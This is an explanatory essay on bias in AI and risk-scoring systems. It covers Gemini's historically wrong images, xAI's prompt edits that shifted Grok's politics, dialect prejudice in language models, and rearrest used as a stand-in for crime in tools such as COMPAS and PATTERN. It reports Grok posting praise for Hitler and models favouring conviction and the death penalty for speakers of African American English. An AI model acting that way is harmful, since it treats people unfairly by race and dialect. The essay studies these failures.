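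Google's attempt at a similar correction failed publicly in February 2024. Its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms when users asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The developers' correction caused the historical errors, but they probably added it because such models learn skewed patterns from pictures.

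The best-documented case of a company changing a chatbot's politics through instructions is xAI's Grok. PolitiFact reported that in early July 2025, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The New York Times had been giving Grok questions from an ideology survey. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

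The Decoder, a technology news site, attributes most of the changes to simple edits of the system prompt, which are quick and cheap. That speed is evidence that developers can change a model's politics without new pretraining text. But the shift to the left on social issues suggests that instructions do not fully control those politics. The instructions also do not explain all of Grok's behaviour that month. On 8 July it posted praise for Hitler, which xAI traced to a faulty code update, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

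Outsiders often cannot tell what a company has changed. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3 in February 2026 with Grok 4.3 in July, and found that the newer version gave opinions on abortion to different users and that the opinions themselves had changed. The audit could not determine whether xAI intended these changes or whether they were a side effect of other training decisions. Grok 3 is no longer available, so nobody can test it further.

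### Prejudice against a dialect

Prejudice against a dialect puts its speakers at a disadvantage, whereas a political stance need not disadvantage any group. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave 12 models tweets in African American English and in standard American English. In one version of the test, each pair of tweets had the same meaning. One speaker might say "I be so happy when I wake up", and the other "I am so happy when I wake up". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker with adjectives such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

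The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in people, including those from the 1930s. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, the newer models described them positively. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text showed that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

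The researchers also invented criminal trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said. The models favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases when the defendant used African American English and in 62.1% when the defendant used standard English. For defendants already guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These results show that dialect alone can change the models' verdicts, but they do not predict what would happen in a court, because the models had to choose between two outcomes with almost no information.

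Larger models processed the dialect better but associated it with stronger negative stereotypes. The researchers also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human ratings, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with them. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-3.5's direct descriptions of African Americans were more favourable than GPT-3's (1.05, compared with 0.22), but its associations with the dialect were almost as negative (−1.03, compared with −1.15).

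Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the prejudice comes from pretraining text, which includes mocking imitations of the dialect. Developers filter out open racism and train models to avoid it, but common sets of ratings contain no examples that teach equal treatment of dialects. As in the nurse example, the bias survives because changing it would not raise the reward. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by altering the pretraining text. If it is right, the prejudice came from the data, and developers failed to remove it.

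Developers may also have made the data worse by filtering it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which filters for cleaning web text removed a disproportionate amount of African American English, leaving it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. A filter meant to remove offensive writing could remove ordinary examples of the dialect, much as the annotators of tweets mistook it for abuse. The paper also cites evidence that reward models often give lower scores to text in the dialect.

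Newer models still show prejudice against African American English. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about 35 pairs of texts that differed only in dialect. All 19 were less likely to call the African American English version professional than the other version, by 77 percentage points on average. They were also 31 points less likely to call its author hireable.

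The models' ratings of professional tone might reflect how employers tend to see informal writing. That explanation is less convincing for intelligence, on which 16 of the 19 models rated speakers of the dialect lower. Törnberg did not repeat the criminal trials, so it is unclear whether these models would still give harsher verdicts.

By contrast, when Törnberg changed only the first name in a short biography, the same 19 models were all more likely to recommend hiring people with Black or Arab names than people with white names. This reverses the discrimination that researchers usually find among human employers. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected a bias that auditors can easily check and left the less visible one alone. If so, fine-tuning can outweigh what a model learned in pretraining, at least where developers look for a problem.

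Fine-tuning aimed at dialect bias has had less success so far. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings as its standard English equivalent. This reduced the bias on several traits, such as intelligence and politeness, when the model rated one tweet at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated both versions together.

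Even before this training, the models were more biased in side-by-side comparisons, although this was not true of every version of Llama. Naming the dialect increased the bias further, which is surprising because the models in the earlier study described African Americans so positively when asked directly. An employer who uses a language model to rank applicants should test it on rankings, because a model that seems nearly fair when it scores people separately may be unfair when it compares them.

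## Recidivism scores: rearrest as a stand-in for crime

The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could replace its label because it already held records of patients' illnesses. Courts and prisons that want to predict crime have no equivalent records of crime. Only about two in five violent crimes in the United States were reported to the police in 2019, according to survey figures cited in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021). The tools that score defendants and prisoners therefore learn to predict rearrest or reconviction, and users treat the result as a prediction of crime.

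To build a risk assessment tool, a developer starts with the files of people released by a court or prison some years ago. The features include age and past arrests, and the label records whether police arrested the person again within a set period, such as two years. The developer often converts the trained model into points that anyone can add up by hand.

The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, includes a score for new arrests. A defendant gets two points for being 22 or younger, three for having another charge pending, one for a past felony conviction, and more for other factors, up to a total of 13. The total is then converted to a score from 1 to 6. A 21-year-old with a pending charge and one felony conviction has at least six points, which gives a score of 4 or more.

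No stage of this process requires knowing who committed a crime. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), which studies people scored by the COMPAS tool, measures recidivism as the time from release to rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, stress that people choose what such tools predict, and note that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, not for who commits crimes. Reconviction is a stricter label because it leaves out arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it still counts only people the police have caught.

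### A distorted feature and a distorted label

These tools usually use arrests twice, with past arrests as a feature and rearrest as the label. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) distinguish errors in the features (feature bias) from errors in the label (label bias). They think feature bias is fairly easy to fix, but call label bias "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning".

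An invented example shows why. Suppose groups A and B each contain 1,000 released prisoners. In each group, half the people have committed four past offences and have a 40% chance of reoffending within two years. The other half have committed eight and have a 60% chance, so both groups reoffend at a rate of 50%. But police patrol B's neighbourhoods more heavily, and make an arrest for half of the offences there and a quarter of those in A's neighbourhoods. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that each person's record shows exactly that share of their past offences, and that nobody reoffends more than once.

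The table shows each person's true risk and the scores that three models would assign, in per cent. The first model learns from actual reoffending, which no real tool can do.

| Person | Prior arrests | True risk | Prior arrests only, trained on reoffending | Prior arrests only, trained on rearrest | Prior arrests and neighbourhood, trained on rearrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, four offences | 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
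| A, eight offences | 2 | 60 | 50 | 17.5 | 15 |
| B, four offences | 2 | 40 | 50 | 17.5 | 20 |
| B, eight offences | 4 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The model trained on reoffending has only feature bias. Two prior arrests mean eight offences in A but four in B. The model has no data on group membership, so it gives both people a score of 50%, which is 10 points too low for the person in A and 10 points too high for the person in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a developer with an accurate label can fix this by adding group membership as an input or by training a separate model for each group. The model then treats an arrest in B as weaker evidence of offending, and every score becomes correct.

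With rearrest as the label, this repair makes the bias worse. The model given the neighbourhood predicts rearrest perfectly, but it gives people in B twice the score of people in A who behave identically, up from about 1.7 times without the neighbourhood. It also ranks the person in B with four offences (20%) above the person in A with eight (15%), even though the person in A is more likely to reoffend.

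### When an extra feature makes the score worse

Many developers give a model every feature they have, on the theory that it will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that this can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is a proxy. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, extra features do no harm. If it differs systematically, the developer should leave out a feature whose correlation with the proxy and correlation with the truth have opposite signs, among people who are alike in the model's other features. (Their proof of this rule assumes that the model's predictions rise or fall in a straight line with the feature.)

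Neighbourhood meets this condition in the example. Among people with two prior arrests, those in B are more likely to be rearrested (20% against 15%) but less likely to reoffend (40% against 60%). An offence is more likely to lead to arrest where there are more police, so for a given arrest record, living in a heavily policed area suggests fewer past offences.

The result comes from comparing average squared errors. Let Y be true behaviour, X the features already in the model, and Ŷ the predictions of a model that also uses the extra feature. Adding that feature changes the error in predicting Y by

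E[Var(Ŷ | X)] − 2 · E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The variance term measures how far the extra feature spreads out the predictions for people with the same X, and it cannot be negative. The covariance is positive if the feature moves predictions towards the truth and negative if it moves them away. In the example, the variance term is about 0.0003 and the average covariance is −0.00125, so adding neighbourhood increases the error by 0.0003 + 0.0025 = 0.0028. But it reduces the error measured against rearrest by 0.0003. A developer can test only against rearrest, so would conclude that neighbourhood had improved the model.

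If people in heavily policed areas really do offend much more, the model should use neighbourhood after all. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. One model used age and past arrests to predict rearrest, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knew who had actually reoffended, the researchers simulated it, giving each person this probability of a new offence:

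logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

Here logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, Z is 1 for an arrest in a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between district and offending. A 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of reoffending if arrested outside a heavily policed district. If ρ is −0.5, someone with the same age and record who was arrested in a heavily policed district has a 31% chance.

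The model without the district predicted simulated offending better when ρ was negative, and the model with it did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. Nobody can observe ρ, so a developer cannot use the arrest records to choose between the models. The effect also appears outside the simulation. In the data released with the hospital study, which include patients' later illnesses, a model trained to predict cost found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients when it used only patients' current health than when it also used past costs and demographics.

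The developer's choice of features therefore affects how much label bias enters the score. In the example, the rearrest label is equally distorted whichever features the model uses. A model with no features would give everyone a score of 18.75%, which treats the groups equally but is useless. Using prior arrests produces a gap of about 1.7 to 1 between the groups, and using neighbourhood widens it to 2 to 1. Replacing the label with true reoffending would remove the gap even if the model kept neighbourhood, so in the repair sense the label is the larger cause here. But that fix isn't available to a developer, who can drop neighbourhood but has no way to obtain a record of every crime.

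Developers may still have reason to keep some features that differ between groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that women are less likely than men with similar records to commit a future violent crime, so a tool that ignores gender overestimates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

### Drug arrests and unrecorded crime

The size of the distortion depends heavily on the type of crime, and drug arrests are probably the most skewed. A robbery victim may call the police, but officers usually learn of a drug sale only if they go looking for it, and they look harder in some places than in others. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that Black and Hispanic Americans who commit drug crimes are substantially more likely to be arrested than white Americans who commit the same crimes. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating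 police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing so.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) examines how this affects risk scores. It uses court records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012 to calculate the scores that four tools would give 10,000 people. The first comparison was between Black and white people of the same sex, with similar ages and arrest records, and the average gap in their scores was small.

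They then estimated the crimes missing from those records. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey that asks people about their own drug use, drunk driving and arrests. For violent and property crimes, they used a survey of victims, who describe the offender and say whether an arrest followed. Dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of the number of crimes. If a group has 50 drug arrests, and police make an arrest for 2% of its drug offences, it committed about 2,500 such offences, of which 2,450 never led to an arrest. The researchers assigned these unrecorded crimes at random within each group, but made people who already had arrests for the same offence more likely to receive them. They then compared Black and white people with similar totals of recorded and estimated crimes.

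The table shows how much higher Black people's scores were on average, in percentage points of each tool's range:

| Tool | Similar arrests | Similar estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

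An auditor who compares people with the same arrest record will therefore conclude that these tools are nearly neutral, even if one person committed far more crimes than another. The gap was smaller for the Public Safety Assessment's violence score than for its general score, and Zilka and colleagues suggest that drug and drunk-driving arrests explain the difference.

These figures mostly measure feature bias. The researchers calculated the existing scores and showed that, for the same estimated behaviour, Black people's longer arrest records gave them more points. They did not retrain any tool on a better label. A tool trained on rearrest may also have label bias in its weights, which this comparison was not designed to isolate.

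The estimates also rest on large assumptions. The researchers applied national arrest rates to a single county, and people may lie in a survey about using drugs. The main results attribute all the estimated crimes to people who already had an arrest record, and the researchers had to assume how unrecorded crimes are spread among them because no public data show this. Zilka and colleagues varied the last two assumptions widely, and the gap between Black and white people persisted. When they multiplied Black people's arrest rates by five, the gap on the general Public Safety Assessment score doubled to 14.2 points. The results for Hispanic people are hard to rely on because they changed so much with the assumptions.

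### Violent crime, where the gap can run the other way

For violent crime, police records point in the opposite direction. Fogliato and colleagues analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white, and calculated the percentage that led to an arrest:

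| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73 | 67 |
| Rape | 27 | 25 |
| Robbery | 36 | 19 |
| Aggravated assault | 62 | 44 |
| Simple assault | 57 | 43 |

Much of this gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders much more. When Fogliato and colleagues compared people within the same state and averaged the results, the gap for simple assault fell from 13 points to 6.

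They also tried to account for the circumstances of each crime, such as whether a weapon was used and whether the victim knew the offender. After this adjustment, the racial difference in arrests was close to zero for assault, but the odds of arrest for robbery were about 27% higher for white offenders than for Black offenders. These estimates changed with the sample and sometimes reversed. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. Neither the 27% nor any other single figure for the effect of race on arrest can be trusted.

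Most violent crimes involve an offender and a victim of the same race, so lower arrest rates for Black offenders also mean that a smaller share of crimes against Black victims leads to an arrest. The lower rates are therefore not necessarily a sign that police favour Black people. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, or that people in heavily policed neighbourhoods may distrust the police too much to help them. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, or to rule out differences in how police forces record crime.

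### Are arrests for violence a good enough label?

Some researchers conclude that developers can largely avoid label bias by predicting only rearrests for violent crimes. They point out that the racial mix of people arrested for violence roughly matches the mix of offenders that victims describe in surveys. Studies of police records also find that white violent offenders are at least as likely to be arrested as Black ones, and police have less discretion over arrests for serious assault than for marijuana possession. Corbett-Davies and Goel find this evidence fairly convincing and recommend predicting arrests for violent crimes to reduce label bias, though they don't consider it a perfect solution.

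The argument is strong as a comparison with drug arrests. But Fogliato and colleagues reply that a match between national averages does not make arrest an equally good measure for everyone. Someone who commits a simple assault in Nashville is twice as likely to be arrested as someone who does so in Memphis. A tool trained on data from both cities will learn to give lower scores to the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis, although they are no less violent. Arrest rates also differ between offences. Few rapes lead to an arrest, so a general violence score may underestimate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit aggravated assault.

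Switching to violent arrests might reverse the bias instead of removing it. Suppose two groups each commit 2,000 drug offences and 100 simple assaults. Police make an arrest for 2% of the drug offences in group A and 4% in group B. For assaults, the arrest rate is 57% in A and 43% in B, the rates that Fogliato and colleagues found for white and Black offenders. A label that counts all arrests then records 97 for A and 123 for B, while one that counts only violent arrests records 57 for A and 43 for B. The groups behaved identically, but B looks more dangerous under the first label and A looks more dangerous under the second.

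Police incident data leave out crimes that nobody reports and usually count Hispanic people as white, and the 16 states do not represent the whole country. The evidence shows that arrests for violent crime depend on more than violence, but it does not establish which racial group a violence score favours in a particular county.

### Repairs and what they assume

Researchers have proposed several corrections for biased labels, but *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that they rely on simplifying assumptions. Different combinations of offending and policing can produce the same arrest records. In the example with groups A and B, 12.5% of A and 25% of B were rearrested because police caught offenders in B twice as often. The records would be the same if police made an arrest for half of all offences in both places and people in B offended twice as often. A correction that is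 right in one case would be badly wrong in the other, and arrest data alone cannot show a developer which case applies.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, deal with this by making the developer state the assumptions openly. Their model treats crime as a hidden quantity and describes how it becomes arrests:

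crime = β · neighbourhood + individual differences

arrests = α · neighbourhood + γ · crime + noise

β is the link between neighbourhood and crime, α is the effect of heavier policing on arrests, and γ is how strongly crime itself leads to arrest. The developer supplies likely values for β and γ from outside knowledge, and the model estimates α from the data. In a simulation based on the one by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, this worked better than either including or dropping neighbourhood, and about as well as training on true crime. The errors were also no longer related to how heavily police patrolled an area.

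However, the researchers had built the simulation, so they could give the model values of β and γ close to the true ones. When they gave it the wrong β, the disparities between neighbourhoods returned. They acknowledge that supplying good values may be unrealistic for crime. It is easier for diabetes, their other example, because blood tests show how many cases doctors miss, and no equivalent test exists for crimes such as burglary. Doctors miss an estimated 29% of cases among diabetics without health insurance and 16% among those with it.

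Even so, the method lets a developer try several values of β and see how much the scores change. The uncertainty matters less for a defendant who is high-risk under every plausible value, but a judge should know if the defendant's category depends on the value chosen. A developer who trains directly on rearrest also makes an assumption about policing, but has no way to vary it.

Zilka and colleagues suggest a simpler repair, giving less weight to past arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest differs most between groups. To estimate how much less, they recommend better local data and long-term surveys of offending. Fogliato and colleagues warn that police incident data alone are not enough to work out the correction, partly because the data do not show which crimes were committed by the same person. A poor correction could make the disparities worse.

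The law can also limit the use of these methods. Several of them work best when the model has data on each person's race, or on something closely related to it. Mikhaeil and colleagues caution that using such information may violate the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, even when the purpose is to make scores fairer.

### PATTERN in American federal prisons

The US Federal Bureau of Prisons scores prisoners with a tool called PATTERN, which Congress required in the First Step Act of 2018. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, says the tool is meant to assess people's "risk of engaging in crime" after release. But PATTERN's label for general recidivism is any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years, including arrests for drunk driving but not for other traffic offences. A separate score predicts rearrest for violence.

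The scores affect how long people spend in prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of participation in approved programmes, and those in the two lower risk categories can earn another five. A prisoner the tool wrongly places in a higher category can therefore lose about 60 days of credit a year.

The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested the tool, PATTERN, on 40,293 people released in the 2019 financial year. Within three years, 46.8% of the men and 31.4% of the women had been rearrested or returned to custody. When one person who had been rearrested or returned to custody was compared with one who had not, PATTERN gave the first person the higher score about three-quarters of the time. But it overpredicted general recidivism for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white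 people. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) also tested the tool for racial and ethnic neutrality.

This overprediction is not label bias, because the review compared the scores with the same recorded outcomes that the tool is meant to predict. Label bias would be a separate error. PATTERN exaggerates Black people's risk of committing crimes by more than the review found if police arrest them more readily for the same conduct, as they seem to for drug offences, and by less if police arrest them less readily, as in the figures for robbery.

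In 2023, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a reconviction label. The National Institute of Justice thought this might reduce some of the overprediction, but in August 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready. Reconviction would help most if the main problem were arrests that do not lead to conviction. It would do little to correct for differences in where police look for crime, since nobody is convicted of an offence that the police never discover. The Justice Department had already reduced the tool's racial impact without a new label, by changing the cut-offs between risk categories.

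## COMPAS: dividing the bias between data and model

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai studied COMPAS, a risk assessment tool used by American courts, and attribute 79.42% of the bias in a model's output to the dataset and 20.58% to the model itself. These figures are weaker evidence that bad data are the main cause than they seem. The 20.58% is not a share of the total bias. The dataset also consists of COMPAS's own scores, so the split does not separate bias in the arrest records from bias in the model that learned from them.

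### ProPublica's findings and Northpointe's reply

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the exact model secret. Defendants fill in a questionnaire when they enter jail, and the software turns their answers into scores from 1 to 10. A score of 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the tool, with its methods set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whom police arrested again within two years. These percentages come from their counts:

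| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 51 | 39 |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59 | 35 |
| Rated medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45 | 23 |
| Rated low, among those arrested again | 28 | 48 |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high | 63 | 59 |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe pointed to the last row, which shows that a higher-risk rating meant about the same thing for both groups. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy the judges who use the scores, but that it looks very different to a defendant the tool misclassifies.

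Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no tool could satisfy both sides in these circumstances. The quantities in the table are linked by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group arrested again, and PPV is the share of people rated higher-risk who were arrested again. FPR and FNR are the two error rates in the third and fourth rows. If two groups have the same PPV but different p, at least one of their error rates must differ.

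Suppose a tool rates as high risk 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its high-risk ratings prove correct. In a group of 100 where police arrest 50 again, it rates 50 people as high risk, and 20 of them are false positives. That is 40% of the 50 people who are not arrested again. In a group of 100 where police arrest 40 again, it rates 40 people as high risk, and 16 of them are false positives, or 27% of the 60 who are not arrested again. The tool passes Northpointe's test because its high-risk ratings are equally accurate for both groups, but it fails ProPublica's because the false positive rates differ.

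The unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence that the model itself is biased. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) makes a similar point about age, which predicts reoffending well. Because Black and white defendants in the data differed in age, even a model that used only age would have passed one test and failed the other. But p is a rate of arrest, not of crime, so the formula cannot show whether the groups differ in behaviour or in how police treat them.

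ProPublica also made a mistake in the published data by keeping some reoffenders whom its two-year cut-off should have excluded. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this raised the overall two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people who did not reoffend and the second only among people who did.

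### The calculation behind the split

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai first tested whether race itself affects the scores, by comparing Black defendants with otherwise similar people in three ways. The first method gives extra weight to people whose characteristics are underrepresented in their racial group, until the groups have similar characteristics. The second matches each Black defendant with a similar person who is not Black. The third, a causal forest, repeatedly splits the records into sets of similar people and compares scores by race within each set. The estimates ranged from 0.124 to 0.190, which they interpret as scores 12% to 19% higher for Black defendants.

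They then measured the overall gap with the disparate impact ratio. This is normally the share of a disadvantaged group that gets a favourable outcome, divided by the share of everyone else that does. A ratio of 1 means equality. Under a common rule of thumb from American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

In the dataset, the ratio was 0.4821. They trained a logistic regression, a standard model for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, on the same data, and its predictions had a ratio of 0.3755. The distance from equality had grown from 0.5179 to 0.6245, an increase of 0.1066. A footnote gives the rest of the calculation:

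0.1066 / 0.5179 = 20.58%

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai assign this 20.58% to the model and the remaining 79.42% to the dataset.

However, 20.58% is the amount by which the model increased the dataset's disparity, not the model's share of the final disparity. That share is 0.1066 / 0.6245, or about 17%, which leaves 83% for the dataset. The difference is small here, but it would be much larger for a model that amplified bias more. If a model doubled the disparity, the increase would be 100%, and the method would attribute none of the final disparity to the dataset, even though half of it came from there.

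The 17% figure depends on which group goes on top of the ratio, and the same two results can give about 35% or 26% instead. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report the inverse ratio, in which Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the dataset and 2.66 times as likely in the predictions. The excess over 1 rose from 1.07 to 1.66, so the model added about 35% of the final excess. Taking logarithms of the ratios makes the model's share about 26%, whichever group is on top.

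The figures of 2.07 and 2.66 also show that the ratio compares high-risk ratings, an unfavourable outcome, so the 0.8 rule does not apply to it directly. In a later test, the ordinary model rated 35% of Black people and 13% of others high risk, a ratio of 0.37. It rated 65% and 87% low risk, a ratio of 0.75. By the usual definition, which compares favourable outcomes, the model therefore falls just short of 0.8 instead of far below it.

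### A dataset made of scores

The larger problem is that the model learned to predict COMPAS's own scores. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe the data as COMPAS's training dataset and attribute its bias to rearrest records, but their appendix gives the outcome as the decile score "that COMPAS produces". ProPublica obtained these scores from the county sheriff after COMPAS had assigned them.

The logistic regression was therefore trained to imitate COMPAS. The figure of 0.4821 already includes the effects of Northpointe's data, its choice of label and its model, and the fall to 0.3755 measures the effect of a second model trained to copy the first. If Northpointe's model had greatly amplified the bias in its arrest data, this calculation would have attributed all of the resulting bias to the dataset.

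Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that they tested common models, not COMPAS itself, but argue that COMPAS probably amplifies bias at least as much because such models perform better than it does. That does not follow, since a less accurate model can amplify bias less. For example, randomly assigned scores would be useless but would show no gap between groups.

The appendix also weakens the causal estimates. The article says that they control for criminal history, but its list of variables doesn't include past offences. ProPublica's analysis found that people with more prior offences tended to get higher scores, so if Black defendants had longer records, the estimates of 12% to 19% include the effect of that difference. Longer records may result from heavier policing, but defendants with different records were still not "otherwise similar" in the information COMPAS used.

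Each row in the data is also only one of a defendant's scores. COMPAS scores defendants separately for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court, and each type of score makes up about a third of the 60,789 rows, so about a third of the "recidivism" data concerns missing a court date. The cut-off for high risk is uncertain too, because the article's main text sets it at 6 and the appendix sets it at 5.

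*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) does include prior offences and, by contrast, finds no effect of race on the COMPAS score, either directly or through a person's criminal record. Black defendants were still about 23 to 27 percentage points more likely to score above 5, but the study attributes the whole gap to hidden factors associated with both race and the score.

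That zero is more an assumption than a measurement. The researchers used software and their own background knowledge to draw a diagram of what causes what, and the diagram has no path from race to the score. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, race affects their criminal records and the diagram is wrong. The two studies' results differ largely because one leaves out criminal history and the other assumes race doesn't affect it.

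An earlier study of American mortgage applications, which Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe, separates data from model more cleanly because it compares human decisions with a model's imitation of them, rather than one model with another. A model trained on lenders' decisions to approve or reject applicants in 2019 increased the racial disparity by over 13%. This figure is also a rate of growth, not the share of the disparity that came from the model.

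### How a cut-off can widen a gap

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that models amplify bias because they maximise accuracy on a biased label, and so treat traits associated with being Black as signs of risk. This explains why a model would reproduce a gap, but not why the gap would grow. A cut-off can widen a gap even when there is no fault in the label or the model.

Suppose the true risk of reoffending is 60% for everyone in group A and 40% for everyone in group B, and a perfect model predicts those probabilities. If the developer labels everyone above 50% high risk, all of A and none of B get the label, so a 20-point gap in risk becomes a 100-point gap in labels. Everyone in A who would not have reoffended is a false positive, and everyone in B who would have is a false negative. With a cut-off of 30% or 70%, both groups would get the same label.

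The data and the probabilities are correct in this example, so the extra 80 points come from the decision to split the probabilities into two categories at 50%. They are therefore developer bias, or the court's responsibility if the court chose the cut-off. But the gap also depends on the data. Without the original 20-point difference, no cut-off could separate the groups. And if the features were enough to predict exactly who would reoffend, the model would label 60% of A and 40% of B high risk, and the gap would stay at 20 points.

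COMPAS shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In ProPublica's figures, the gap between Black and white defendants was 12 points for rearrest but 24 points for medium or high ratings. Chouldechova found that people with the same score had similar rearrest rates whatever their race. Replacing each score with its rearrest rate would therefore give a gap of about 12 points, so the other 12 come mainly from sorting people into two categories. (The mistake in the rearrest data makes this approximate.)

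This division is better than 79 to 21 because it starts from rearrests instead of scores. Half of the 24-point gap is in the arrest records, and the cut-off adds the other half. If both groups had the same distribution of rearrest risk, the whole gap would disappear, while showing judges probabilities instead of categories would leave 12 points. The difference in the records is therefore still the larger cause, measured by how much of the gap each repair would remove. As in other cases, shares measured this way need not add up to 100%. Whether the difference in the records is a fault in the data depends on how much of it comes from policing.

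Probabilities would not solve the problem entirely, since a judge must still release or detain each person. The cutoff for high risk also affects the disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above as high risk, Black defendants who were not arrested again were three times as likely as white ones to be given that label, instead of about twice as likely.

*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) divides an error in voter records between a model and the rule that turns its probabilities into labels. The study examined a commercial file that estimates the probability that each American voter belongs to each of several racial groups, then labels the voter with the most likely one. In North Carolina, where voters can state their own race, the file labelled 28.2% fewer people as African American than reported being so.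 Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall, and choosing the most likely label accounted for 11.9.

These parts add up because Dong and colleagues could compare the totals from the voters' own answers, the probabilities and the labels. They also proved that choosing the most likely label can create bias even when the probabilities are well calibrated. Assigning labels jointly, so that their totals match those from the probabilities, removed this part of the error with almost no loss of individual accuracy and no new data. A court could hardly use that method, because it might give different labels to two defendants with nearly identical risks.

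Some amplification is unavoidable for a model that must make the most accurate yes-or-no predictions. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, measure it as the average difference between a model's predictions and the true labels, both coded as 0 or 1. In one of their examples, the true label is 1 in 75% of cases and the features are weak. The most accurate possible model predicts 1 almost every time, because the features rarely provide enough evidence for 0. (Their measure concerns the balance between labels, not between groups of people, but the mechanism is the same as with groups A and B.)

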